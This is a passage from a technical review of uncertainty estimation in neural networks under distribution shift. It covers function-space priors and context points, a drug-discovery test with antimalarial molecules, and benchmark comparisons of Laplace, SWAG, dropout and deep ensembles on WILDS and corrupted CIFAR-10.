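Since the new method uses dropout, the fairest baseline is dropout without the penalty. Hao and Kuruoglu report this baseline and a version that keeps dropout but uses Gaussian priors. The table gives means over ten runs. The last three columns are AUROCs for detecting images that differ from the ordinary test images, and "corrupted" means CIFAR-10 photographs damaged at the highest of three severities.

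| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10: SVHN | CIFAR-10: corrupted | Fashion-MNIST: MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 86.5% | 92.3% | 85.3% | 71.8% | 81.2% |
| Dropout, Gaussian priors | 86.7% | 92.3% | 86.5% | 72.6% | 97.1% |
| Dropout, Student's t priors | 86.5% | 92.4% | 84.9% | 71.4% | 99.7% |
| Original method, reimplemented | 74.4% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 66.3% | 99.6% |

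The Student's t method was 12 percentage points more accurate than the original on CIFAR-10, but the heavy tails do not explain the gain, because dropout alone was just as accurate, and so was dropout with Gaussian priors. Hao and Kuruoglu also tested the method on MNIST and two medical datasets. On all five datasets, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of dropout's, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

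The reimplementation of the original method is also a weak baseline. Its accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of mean-field variational inference on every dataset, which suggests that its weights had substantial variance, instead of the variance of $10^{-20}$ that Rudner and colleagues used. In their own experiments, the penalised network was slightly more accurate than MAP.

The penalty raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST with a network trained on Fashion-MNIST from 81.2 to 99.7 per cent. Most of that gain depended on using KMNIST images as context points. With context points from the training images instead, the AUROC was 85.6 per cent. In the same test, the AUROC varied erratically with $\nu$, from 99.8 per cent at $\nu=3$ to 90.5 at $\nu=10$ and 99.1 at $\nu=20$. If heavier tails improved detection, the AUROC should change more steadily with $\nu$.

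One of the medical tests involves a covariate shift, although Hao and Kuruoglu list it under out-of-distribution detection. The network learned to recognise organs in horizontal slices of body scans, and the test measured how well its uncertainty identified slices of the same organs taken from the side. The penalty raised the AUROC from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent, but the context images were slices of these organs from a third direction. The AUROC also doesn't show whether the network misclassified the side views, which would have justified more uncertainty.

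In their main test under shift, Hao and Kuruoglu trained on unrotated images and rotated the test images of all five datasets by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They report that their method had higher accuracy and lower negative log-likelihood than the other methods in most cases, but in some it differed only marginally from dropout. On one medical dataset, PathMNIST, mean-field inference and MAP had a lower negative log-likelihood than their method. Averaging over dropout patterns could account for much of this robustness, as it does for the method's accuracy on unrotated images. The rotation curves show accuracy and likelihood but not calibration error.

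### Better features for the covariance

Random features carry little information about which images are alike. *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors* (Hao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses features from a large model trained on images paired with text. Similar models also generate the 9,000 context images for each dataset. The penalty is Gaussian, and dropout again provides the approximate posterior.

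They tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10:

| Features | Context points | Accuracy | AUROC for detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | Generated images | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Large model | Training images | 83.9% | 80.9% |
| Random network | Generated images | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| No penalty (dropout alone) | None | 81.6% | 81.3% |

With random features, the penalty gave no benefit over dropout on either measure. The large model's features raised accuracy by about two points whichever context points were used, but detection improved only when both the features and the context points were changed. So the covariance can improve results, at least when its features were learned from a much larger set of images. With a quarter of the training data, the penalty gave 74.9 per cent accuracy, against 70.5 for dropout, although the dropout figure varied by nearly six points between runs.

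The full method was also better at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the severity where detection was easiest, its AUROC was 74.0 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for dropout. These figures don't measure accuracy or calibration on the corrupted images.

The two 2026 papers report very different scores for the original method. For detecting MNIST after training on Fashion-MNIST, Hao and colleagues report an AUROC of 83.8 per cent, while Hao and Kuruoglu report 99.6 per cent. The difference most likely comes from the choice of context points, because dropout, mean-field inference and MAP, which don't use them, have identical scores in both papers.

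### No posterior variance

A network trained with the original penalty is a MAP network, so its uncertainty has no epistemic term. All the entropy of its predictions counts as noise, even when it comes from a lack of data. This total can be used to decide which cases to refer to an expert, but it doesn't show whether more data would help, which is needed to choose which examples to label next.

The lack of variance matters more in regression, where the penalty pulls predictions at context points towards zero, or towards the average label if the user has centred the labels, and the network outputs no error bar. Bayesian optimisation would have no $V(x)$ with which to reward exploration.

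Dropout restores some variance, but the penalty pushes that variance towards zero at the context points, as in the model of ship movements. If half the passes give a logit of 3 and half give −3, their average is zero, but the penalty is the same as if every pass gave 3. An ensemble of separately trained networks also provides some disagreement, but training five members would take 12 to 15 times as long as training one ordinary network.

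The penalty also treats context images with unclear labels the same as those that are merely unusual. On their slides, Rudner and colleagues suggest corrupted or otherwise altered training images as an alternative source of context points. A slightly blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but the penalty pulls all its logits towards zero. Using such images could therefore make a network less confident about shifted images that it classifies correctly.

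## Choosing context points, and a test in drug discovery

Context points have no labels, so choosing them only specifies where the network should follow the prior. Cinquin and colleagues recommend covering the inputs on which people might plausibly use the model after deployment, so choosing the points requires predicting the covariate shift.

The prior determines what the network should predict at the context points, and it can be wrong. In the straight-line model with one observation of 2 at $x=1$, the prediction at $x=3$ is 3.2. Adding a context point at $x=3$ with the penalty $\tfrac12f(3)^2$ lowers that prediction to 0.39 and the prediction at the training input from 1.6 to 0.98. If the true line keeps rising, both predictions get worse. A penalty one hundredth as strong would lower the prediction at $x=3$ only to 2.99.

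### Where context points come from

Context points mainly come from noise, altered copies of the training inputs, a related dataset, or an unlabelled sample from the domain where the model will be used. Noise requires no extra data, but it may lie far from any real input or fail to cover the shifted inputs. Rudner and colleagues drew context points uniformly between the lowest and highest training values in their regression tests of function-space variational inference, so none lay beyond the training range.

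Noise can still work well as context for images. Rudner and colleagues tested whether a network trained on Fashion-MNIST could detect NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The AUROC was 74.9 per cent for the MAP estimate and 95.0 per cent for their method with plain images as context. Using KMNIST characters as context instead raised it only slightly, to 97.3 per cent.

More realistic context points can make some results worse. Cinquin and Bamler found that using KMNIST images as context points greatly improved detection with their regularised divergence, but raised the calibration error on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images from 0.020 to 0.042. When they trained Sun and colleagues' method on MNIST, accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.8 per cent with noise whose pixels were each drawn from the training images, but 94.3 per cent with KMNIST. With their version of Rudner and colleagues' method,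 detection accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was slightly lower with KMNIST (77.9 per cent) than with uniform noise (80.2 per cent).

Rudner and colleagues also tried training images, both unchanged and altered, as context points for the previous section's penalty on predictions. The detection columns give AUROCs.

| Context points | Fashion-MNIST: detecting MNIST | CIFAR-10: detecting SVHN | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: calibration error |
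|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAP) | 94.9% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 3.0% |
| Training images | 97.6% | 92.1% | 94.9% | 1.7% |
| Altered training images | 97.7% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 1.4% |
| KMNIST or CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.1% | 2.1% |

On CIFAR-10, altered training images worked at least as well as the extra photographs from CIFAR-100. Unaltered training images improved calibration but not detection. But these tests all involve semantic shift, so they do not show whether altered images make the network underconfident on shifted inputs that it classifies correctly.

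Ordinary validation data are of little help in choosing the context distribution. Rudner and colleagues chose it for variational inference by likelihood on held-out training data, but accuracy in the table varies by only 0.4 percentage points, while detection varies by nearly eight.

Extra inputs seem to help most when labels are scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the penalty raised accuracy from 72.7 to 78.3 per cent and lowered the calibration error from 19.7 to 11.1 per cent. With half of them, accuracy was slightly lower with the penalty (92.0 per cent) than without it (92.5 per cent).

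### When context points reveal the test shift

A sample from the deployment domain is the most relevant source, and in the extreme case it consists of the test inputs themselves. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) describes transductive learning, in which the inputs that need labels are a finite set available during training. A chemist who has to rank a fixed catalogue of molecules can therefore legitimately use the catalogue as context. A hospital that wants its classifier to cope with whatever scanner it buys next has no inputs from that scanner to use. Testing a method with context points from the test distribution shows only how it handles a shift that the user has foreseen.

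Many published tests fall between these cases, because the context points resemble the test inputs without matching them exactly. Examples are the tests that use KMNIST characters as context for detecting MNIST digits, and the body-scan tests in the previous section.

A fair comparison would give rival methods, such as ensembles, the same unlabelled inputs. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) trains ensemble members to agree on the familiar inputs in an unlabelled set and disagree on the novel ones. Ideally, all members label familiar inputs correctly but each assigns novel inputs to a different class, so disagreement reveals novelty. Too much disagreement would cause false alarms on familiar inputs.

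Linearised Laplace could use the same inputs to set its prior precision, much as Kristiadi and colleagues tuned theirs on noise. Volpi and colleagues choose a classifier's settings directly on the unlabelled data, although they address a shift in class proportions. Networks can also be pretrained on unlabelled inputs, and methods that reweight the training data by density ratios already need them. Another useful control is to use the same method with context points from the training set, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of the extra data.

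### Antimalarial molecules and four ways to split them

Drug discovery suits context points because measuring a molecule's activity is expensive, while databases list millions of unmeasured molecules. In *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions*, Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2023) built a test from the results of a search for molecules that stop malaria parasites developing in the liver. The search covered 538,273 molecules and measured the 9,963 most promising at several concentrations.

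Klarner and colleagues labelled a molecule active if a concentration of at most 1.5 micromolar halved the parasites' development, and inactive if halving it took at least 3 micromolar. They discarded the 652 molecules in between, and another 1,161 that harmed liver cells or interfered with the measurement. This left 849 active and 7,301 inactive molecules.

Two types of fingerprint represent each molecule as a list of the substructures it contains. Extended-connectivity (EC) fingerprints record circular neighbourhoods around atoms, and RDKit fingerprints record substructures of any shape. The similarity $k$ of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number found in either. If one has 40 substructures, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is $30/60=0.5$.

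The distance between a training set and a test set then follows from average similarities:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(\text{train},\text{train})}+\overline{k(\text{test},\text{test})}-2\,\overline{k(\text{train},\text{test})}.$$

This is the maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero if molecules are on average as similar across the two sets as within them. With an average similarity of 0.3 within each set and 0.2 across them, the squared discrepancy is 0.2. Klarner and colleagues measured it for four ways of splitting the data:

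| Split | How it separates the molecules | Shift, EC | Shift, RDKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scaffold | By core structure | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Weight | By a cut-off in molecular weight | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spectral | By clustering similar molecules together | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The scaffold split produces little shift because molecules with different scaffolds can still be nearly identical. The molecular test in WILDS also splits molecules by scaffold, so its shift may be milder than it appears. The weight and spectral splits considerably change the proportion of active molecules, which can happen under covariate shift.

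### The method and its rivals

Klarner and colleagues' method, Q-SAVI, uses Rudner and colleagues' function-space variational inference, with molecules as context points. At every training step, it draws a fresh sample of these points from two million molecules in ZINC, a database of commercially available compounds. The prior over the logits at these molecules has a mean near zero and little correlation between molecules. Larger prior variances generally gave better test results, while the number of context points per step mattered less.

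ZINC represents the domain that chemists search, and the same sample was used for all four splits, so the context was not tailored to any one shift. However, the prior encodes little chemical knowledge. A logit of zero means a 50 per cent chance of activity, but only 10 per cent of the labelled molecules are active, even though these had already passed a first screen.

Of the competing methods, logistic regression, random forests, ordinary networks and ensembles of five networks used no unlabelled molecules. Two kinds of graph-based network, GIN and the larger GROVER, were pretrained on them. GIN learned to fill in hidden parts of molecules from the ZINC database, and GROVER used a second database as well as ZINC. Klarner and colleagues also tested four methods designed for learning across several domains, with three groups of training molecules as the domains. These four generally did worse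 than the other methods.

The settings for every method were tuned on a validation set made with the same type of split as the test set. This is more demanding than the usual practice of tuning on data similar to the training set, and it meant that every method was tuned with some information about the kind of shift in the test set.

### Results in both directions

The table gives the AUROC for telling active molecules from inactive ones, averaged over ten runs. Where a cell has two values, the first is for EC and the second for RDKit fingerprints. GIN and GROVER do not use fingerprints, but the spectral split depends on the encoding.

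| | Spectral | Weight | Scaffold | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.583, 0.551 | 0.626, 0.632 | 0.684, 0.698 | 0.704, 0.687 |
| Random forest | 0.576, 0.552 | 0.592, 0.567 | 0.605, 0.642 | 0.696, 0.690 |
| Ordinary network | 0.574, 0.571 | 0.614, 0.577 | 0.625, 0.631 | 0.720, 0.692 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.589, 0.571 | 0.644, 0.594 | 0.679, 0.697 | 0.720, 0.710 |
| Pretrained GIN | 0.588, 0.559 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
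| GROVER | 0.574, 0.544 | 0.623 | 0.689 | 0.701 |
| Q-SAVI | 0.606, 0.603 | 0.650, 0.643 | 0.657, 0.701 | 0.708, 0.681 |

Q-SAVI had the highest AUROC on the two most shifted splits with both encodings. On the spectral split, it beat the deep ensemble by 0.017 with one encoding and 0.032 with the other, with standard errors of about 0.007. Other methods often did better on the milder splits. Q-SAVI scored well below logistic regression with EC fingerprints on the scaffold split, and it had the lowest score in the table with RDKit fingerprints on the random split.

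The gain is small compared with the drop caused by the shift. The ensemble's AUROC with EC fingerprints was 0.131 lower on the spectral split than on the random one. Even Q-SAVI's AUROC of 0.606 is only about 0.1 above chance.

Brier scores barely differed. On the spectral split, Q-SAVI scored 0.130 and 0.112, and the deep ensemble 0.133 and 0.110. On the weight split, Q-SAVI had the best scores, 0.047 and 0.048, against 0.048 and 0.052 for the ensemble. These scores are a weak measure of the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because active molecules are rare. On the random split, a constant forecast of 10.4 per cent would score 0.093, and the methods in the table scored between 0.085 and 0.090.

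Chemists usually test only the molecules at the top of a ranking. Q-SAVI's results are less favourable on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on those molecules. On the spectral split, Q-SAVI and the ensemble were nearly equal with EC fingerprints (0.221 and 0.217), although Q-SAVI led with RDKit fingerprints (0.165 against 0.144). On the random split, random forests scored 0.292 and 0.294, far above Q-SAVI's 0.239 and 0.208.

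The ordinary network is the closest control because it had the same architecture and optimiser as Q-SAVI but a different training objective. On the spectral split, Q-SAVI improved on it by 0.032 with both encodings. That gain may come partly from the extra molecules and partly from the function-space penalty. Pretraining on unlabelled molecules raised GIN's AUROC by 0.039 on the EC version of this split and by 0.008 on the RDKit version, so other methods can also benefit from such molecules. An ensemble of pretrained networks, or Q-SAVI with training molecules as context, would have made the comparison more informative.

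### Molecules from later in a project

Klarner and colleagues also used the Merck Molecular Activity Challenge, a collection of 15 datasets from Merck's own drug projects. The test molecules date from later in each project than the training molecules, so the shift reflects how the chemists' work actually changed. They could not use ZINC molecules as context points because Merck had anonymised the structures. Instead, they tested on the three most shifted datasets and took context points from the other twelve. The targets in the three test datasets were HIV protease, DPP4 (an enzyme involved in diabetes) and NK1 (a receptor in the nervous system).

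The task was regression, using two encodings of the molecules. Count vectors record how often each substructure occurs, while bit vectors record only whether it occurs. Q-SAVI had the lowest mean squared error in all six combinations. For HIV protease with count vectors, its error was 0.682, compared with 0.768 for an ordinary network. Klarner and colleagues call the improvements substantial and statistically significant, but the lead over the next-best method exceeded twice its standard error in only two of the six combinations. The test included neither a deep ensemble nor a pretrained network, and it measured only prediction error, not uncertainty.

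### Interpolating between labelled and context molecules

Kim, Willette and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Molecular Property Prediction via Densifying Scarce Labeled Data*, use the same context molecules differently. Training works as follows:

1. Take a labelled molecule and draw a random number of context molecules, possibly none.
2. Use a learned function to merge them into a single representation. The order of the molecules does not matter.
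3. Predict from the merged representation and compare the result with the labelled molecule's own label.
4. In an outer loop, adjust the merging function so that the resulting network has a low loss on other unlabelled molecules, which receive random labels from a standard normal distribution.

At prediction time, the network receives only the new molecule. Mixing context molecules into a labelled molecule without changing its label assumes that activity changes little in the direction of the context molecules. Q-SAVI instead treats activity at the context molecules as unknown.

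Random labels look like an odd training target. If the outer loss is the squared error, however, its average over random labels is

$$\mathbb E_y\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=f(x)^2+1.$$

The outer loop therefore favours predictions near zero on unlabelled molecules, like the penalty in the previous section, but it adjusts only the merging function. Kim and colleagues found that the true labels worked about as well as random ones. For DPP4 with count vectors, for example, one version of the method had an error of 0.970 with true labels and 0.984 with random ones.

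They tested two designs for the merging function, Deep Sets and Set Transformer. They also applied the outer loop to Manifold Mixup, an existing method that interpolates between hidden representations. The table gives mean squared errors.

| | HIV protease: count, bit | DPP4: count, bit | NK1: count, bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.768, 2.118 | 1.393, 1.094 | 0.443, 0.399 |
| Q-SAVI | 0.682, 0.664 | 1.332, 1.028 | 0.436, 0.387 |
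| Manifold Mixup with outer loop | 0.484, 0.804 | 1.190, 1.217 | 0.430, 0.536 |
| Deep Sets | 0.555, 0.364 | 0.984, 0.963 | 0.455, 0.376 |
| Set Transformer | 0.390, 0.726 | 1.121, 0.986 | 0.429, 0.397 |

The lowest error on HIV protease was over 40 per cent below Q-SAVI's with either encoding, but the best design differed between the two encodings. Deep Sets did better than Q-SAVI in five of the six combinations, and Set Transformer did better than Q-SAVI in four. A chemist without labels for the new molecules would not know which design to use. On NK1, where the covariate shift is smallest, there was almost no gain.

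Both the context molecules and the outer loop seem to be necessary. Without the outer loop, errors for HIV protease were between 1.0 and 1.2, whether or not training used context molecules. With count vectors, these errors were larger than the ordinary network's. Kim and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty, so their results show how accurate the model is under covariate shift, but not whether it is more uncertain where its predictions are wrong.

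### A prior that depends on the test input

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei avoid external context points by making the prior depend on the input that needs a prediction. For two classes, let $p_n$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the first class at training input $x_n$, and $p_*$ the same probability at the test input $x_*$. Their prior is

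$$p(w\mid x_{1:N},x_*)\;\propto\;p_*(1-p_*)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_n(1-p_n).$$

This equals the likelihood of having seen every input twice, once with each label. Each input contributes a factor equal to the product of its two label probabilities, which is largest when both are one half. The test input in effect becomes its own context point. Weights that predict 99 per cent there have a factor of 0.0099 instead of 0.25, so their prior density is about 25 times lower.

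Suppose the logit at the test input would have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 without the extra factor. Including the factor moves the most probable logit to about 1.1, which lowers the confidence at that logit from 95 to 74 per cent. The variance also falls, to about 1.6, so confidence drops because the logits move towards zero rather than because they vary more.

Computing a new posterior for every test input would take too long, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to predict it. This network takes the features of the test input and the average features of the training data, and outputs a Gaussian over the last-layer weights. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the method misses the same shifts as other last-layer methods.

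Training the second network requires examples of shifted data. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance. They prove that at least one sample will probably resemble the test distribution if there are enough samples and the training data cover every region where test inputs occur. Training also penalises differences in performance between samples.

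The number of samples needed can be very large. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 10 per cent of the training images and 90 per cent of the test images were corrupted. A random sample of 20 training images has a chance of about 7 in a million of being at least half corrupted, and less than 1 in $10^{15}$ of being 90 per cent corrupted. Training used about 250 such samples, so the theorem cannot explain the results. The weight on the KL term was also only 0.001 to 0.01 in the experiments, which makes the prior's influence much weaker than in the example above.

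The method did well on two artificial problems. In the first, the training inputs ranged from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. The method's root-mean-square error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 for the best rival. A perfect model would score about 0.058, because the labels are noisy. In the second, the training data had a gap in the middle. The method's accuracy of 90.0 per cent equalled the best rival's, and its calibration error was 0.011 against 0.018.

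On real data, Slavutsky and Blei report that their method had the highest accuracy in six image tests and the lowest or comparable error in three regression tests, but they give no calibration or likelihood results for these tests. They compare it with three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data or on its density, but not with deep ensembles, linearised Laplace or function-space inference. The training sets contained labelled examples of each shift, including 500 corrupted images for CIFAR-10, so these experiments do not test a shift that is entirely new to the network.

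## How the methods compare on shifted data

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the baselines, datasets and settings used to test it. A few studies instead test many methods under one protocol. Their results address three separate questions: whether a method stays accurate under a shift, whether its confidence still matches its accuracy, and whether it gives unfamiliar inputs higher uncertainty than familiar ones.

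### Temperature scaling, ensembles and Laplace

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured the accuracy and calibration of dropout, variational inference, ensembles and temperature scaling at increasing levels of shift. They did not test the Laplace approximation. According to the summary of their results by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), deep ensembles did best and stochastic variational inference did worst.

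Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfidence. It divides every logit by one number $T$, which the user fits on labelled validation data after training. With two classes, a logit of 4 gives 98 per cent confidence, and $T=2$ lowers this to 88 per cent. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but fell behind ensembles as the shift grew.

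Laplace with the probit formula divides a two-class logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the logit's variance. If $v$ were 7.6 at every input, this would be the same as temperature scaling with $T=2$. Laplace can therefore improve on temperature scaling only by setting a different overall level of confidence or by giving a larger $v$ to inputs where the network is more often wrong.

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) compared two last-layer versions of Laplace with ensembles and other Bayesian methods on rotated MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10. The default version kept the accuracy of the MAP network, had the lowest calibration error on ordinary images, and was competitive with the ensemble under shift. The second version did best under shift but was slightly less well calibrated on ordinary images. However, Daxberger and colleagues chose it because it was the most robust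 to shift of the many versions they had tried, while the other methods used the settings recommended in their original papers.

Their detection results show how little a fall in confidence can mean. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had these average scores on sets of unfamiliar images, which test semantic shift:

| | Confidence on unfamiliar images | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 76.1% | 92.1% |
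| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Laplace, shift-robust version | 55.7% | 92.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8% | 88.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0% |

The shift-robust version lowered confidence by 20 points but barely changed the AUROC. It must have lowered confidence on familiar images too, so the ranking stayed almost the same.

Daxberger and colleagues also applied last-layer Laplace to existing networks for five WILDS datasets. They report that it was much better calibrated than MAP and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted test sets. Temperature scaling did about as well, which suggests that much of the gain may have come from lowering confidence on all inputs rather than from assigning higher variance to likely mistakes. Laplace still has a practical advantage over ensembles because it added almost nothing to the training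 and prediction time of a single network.

### How far confidence falls when accuracy falls

Seligmann and colleagues report a signed calibration error, which keeps the sign of the gap between accuracy and confidence in each confidence bin. Summed over all bins, it equals accuracy minus average confidence, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the average confidence. The table lists the results of this calculation for a 20-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images at the highest level of corruption. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights the optimiser passed through late in training.

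| | Accuracy: clean, corrupted | Confidence: clean, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 92.5%, 68.9% | 97.0%, 90.6% | 0.217 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4%, 69.0% | 96.4%, 89.3% | 0.203 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.8%, 58.4% | 94.4%, 85.2% | 0.268 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7%, 62.9% | 92.0%, 77.0% | 0.141 |
| SWAG | 92.1%, 69.6% | 87.9%, 70.8% | 0.018 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4%, 73.3% | 94.1%, 80.8% | 0.075 |
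| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 90.3%, 59.2% | 83.5%, 64.6% | 0.055 |

The MAP network lost 24 points of accuracy but only 6 points of confidence, and last-layer Laplace hardly changed this. Confidence fell less than accuracy for every method, including SWAG, which had the lowest calibration error. SWAG was underconfident by 4 points on clean images, and the corruption erased that underconfidence. A method that is too cautious on ordinary data will look well calibrated at some level of shift, so which method ranks best depends on the level tested.

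Dropout, by contrast, had the lowest calibration error of all the methods on clean images, at 0.008, but its error was 0.141 on corrupted images. Calibration on ordinary test data is therefore a poor predictor of calibration under shift.

Closeness to the true posterior did not predict accuracy. An ensemble of dropout networks gave predictions closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the deep ensemble did, but it classified 66.6 per cent of the corrupted images correctly, against 73.3 per cent for the deep ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that the posterior average can itself be inaccurate on noisy images.

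### Realistic shifts in images and text

Seligmann and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on six WILDS datasets. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on four of them. In FMoW, the network classifies satellite images by land use, and the test images come from different years than the training images. In Amazon, it predicts the star ratings given by new reviewers. In CivilComments, which tests subpopulation shift, it identifies toxic comments, and the table gives scores for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. The networks for iWildCam and FMoW started from weights pretrained on other photographs. The two text tasks used DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, with a small classifier on top.

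| | iWildCam | FMoW | Amazon | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 70.8%, 0.140 | 51.8%, 0.353 | 65.5%, 0.067 | 42.0%, 0.353 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4%, 0.053 | 37.1%, 0.449 | 65.4%, 0.067 | 42.4%, 0.348 |
| SWAG | 73.3%, 0.117 | 52.0%, 0.327 | 63.9%, 0.032 | 44.8%, 0.197 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0%, 0.138 | 51.5%, 0.349 | 65.7%, 0.020 | 32.6%, 0.417 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 71.8%, 0.097 | 50.9%, 0.293 | 69.5%, 0.154 | 53.7%, 0.362 |
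| Deep ensemble | 75.2%, 0.019 | 56.9%, 0.128 | 65.9%, 0.058 | 41.9%, 0.349 |

Ensembles improved both accuracy and calibration by a wide margin on the image tasks but gave almost no benefit on text. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all members of the text ensembles converged to the same solution because they started from the same pretrained weights. But the image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights, with only their last layers initialised differently, and trained for a similar number of steps, so the cause may lie in the language model or the task.

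Variational inference in the last layer raised accuracy on both text tasks, but on Amazon it more than doubled the calibration error. It was also more accurate than MAP on Amazon reviewers seen in training, at 73.0 per cent against 67.8. It lost 3.5 points under the shift while MAP lost 2.3, so its higher accuracy on the shifted data does not reflect greater robustness. The two studies that ran these tasks date from 2021 and 2023, so their results are weak evidence about today's much larger models. They are no evidence about freely generated text, because the tasks only involve choosing from a few labels.

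In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments, Laplace cut the calibration error on iWildCam by more than half, made no difference on Amazon, and made results much worse on FMoW. Daxberger and colleagues had found clear gains on FMoW and both text tasks. Both groups used the same software library, and Seligmann and colleagues tuned the prior precision with its built-in functions. But they used different base networks and averaged predictions differently. Seligmann and colleagues drew ten sets of last-layer weights, whereas Daxberger and colleagues recommend the probit formula.

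On RxRx1, a dataset of cell images with 1,139 classes, drawing 100 sets of weights instead of ten raised the accuracy of Laplace from 1.0 to 6.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for MAP. On FMoW, drawing 100 sets made no difference. Seligmann and colleagues call this a fundamental failure of the approximation, but the loss of accuracy was avoidable. A last layer is linear in its weights, so the average logits under the Gaussian are those of the trained network. Taking the predicted class from these average logits would have kept the MAP accuracy, and Laplace would have changed only the confidence.

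The small error bars on the ensemble results can be misleading. On most of these datasets, Seligmann and colleagues trained one more network than an ensemble needs and formed each ensemble by leaving out a different network. Two five-member ensembles built this way share four members, so their scores vary less than those of independent ensembles would.

### A noise setting and a normalisation layer

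Two details of the WILDS evaluation mattered more than the choice of Bayesian method. The first concerns PovertyMap, where a network estimates an area's wealth from satellite images of countries outside its training set. Every method's intervals were much too narrow, with an average gap between nominal and actual coverage of 0.38 for MAP, 0.39 for Laplace and 0.28 for the ensemble.

All the methods assumed Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the value on which MAP training had settled. The typical error was 0.42 even on familiar countries. For a fixed noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average log-likelihood of a MAP network depends only on its mean squared error:

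$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{\text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The squared error on new countries was 0.267, which gives a log-likelihood of $-12.0$ with $\sigma^2=0.01$. Setting $\sigma^2$ to 0.177, the squared error on familiar countries, would raise this to $-0.8$, whereas the best Bayesian method reached only $-3.6$. Adjusting $\sigma^2$ on held-out data would therefore have helped far more than any of the Bayesian methods, but the comparison doesn't include this baseline.

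Batch normalisation usually rescales new images with averages stored during training. When Seligmann and colleagues instead used the averages of each test batch on Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images from several hospitals, the accuracy gap between the old hospitals and the new one disappeared. They therefore left Camelyon17 out of their main comparison, and used batch averages in all their other networks with batch normalisation. With batch averages, each prediction depends on the other images in the batch, so these networks use unlabelled test inputs, and a clinic that sends one scan at a time could not reproduce the result.

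### Why ensembles are hard to beat

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation for the strength of ensembles. They ask how much a prediction $p$ would change if one both reweighted the training examples at random and trained with a new random seed. The disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb E_{D,s}\,p)-\mathbb E_D\,H(\mathbb E_s\,p)}_{\text{data}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_D\big[H(\mathbb E_s\,p)-\mathbb E_s\,H(p)\big]}_{\text{seeds}},$$

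where $D$ stands for the reweighted data, $s$ for the seed and $H$ for entropy. Suppose two seeds give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on one reweighted dataset, and 0.8 and 0.4 on another. The data part is then 0.006 and the seed part 0.094. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seed, so it captures roughly the second part. In their experiments, this was the larger part.

The Laplace approximation describes the weights around a single trained network, so it leaves out disagreement between separate training runs. Jain and Bates also prove that the total approaches the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty as the data grow, but they assume that enough data would determine every weight. That assumption fails for the weights on dead pixels, because no number of ordinary digits would determine them.

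In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg likewise conclude that combining several fully trained networks gives the best uncertainty estimates. They add that some methods that use a single network, and measure an input's distance to training examples in its feature space, detect unfamiliar inputs about as well. They rate last-layer Laplace but not Laplace over all the weights, and their timeline includes no function-space variational method. Seligmann and colleagues also left out function-space priors. The evidence for function-space methods therefore comes from their developers' own tests, such as those showing accuracy equal to an ensemble's on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 and small gains in drug discovery.

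Ensembles also use more computation. A five-member ensemble takes five times as long to train as one network, while SWAG took at most 1.5 times as long and last-layer variational inference between 1.6 and 3.7 times. Seligmann and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of the same size, not with one larger network trained with the same amount of computation, so part of the ensembles' lead may come from the extra computation.

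### Flagging a group missing from training

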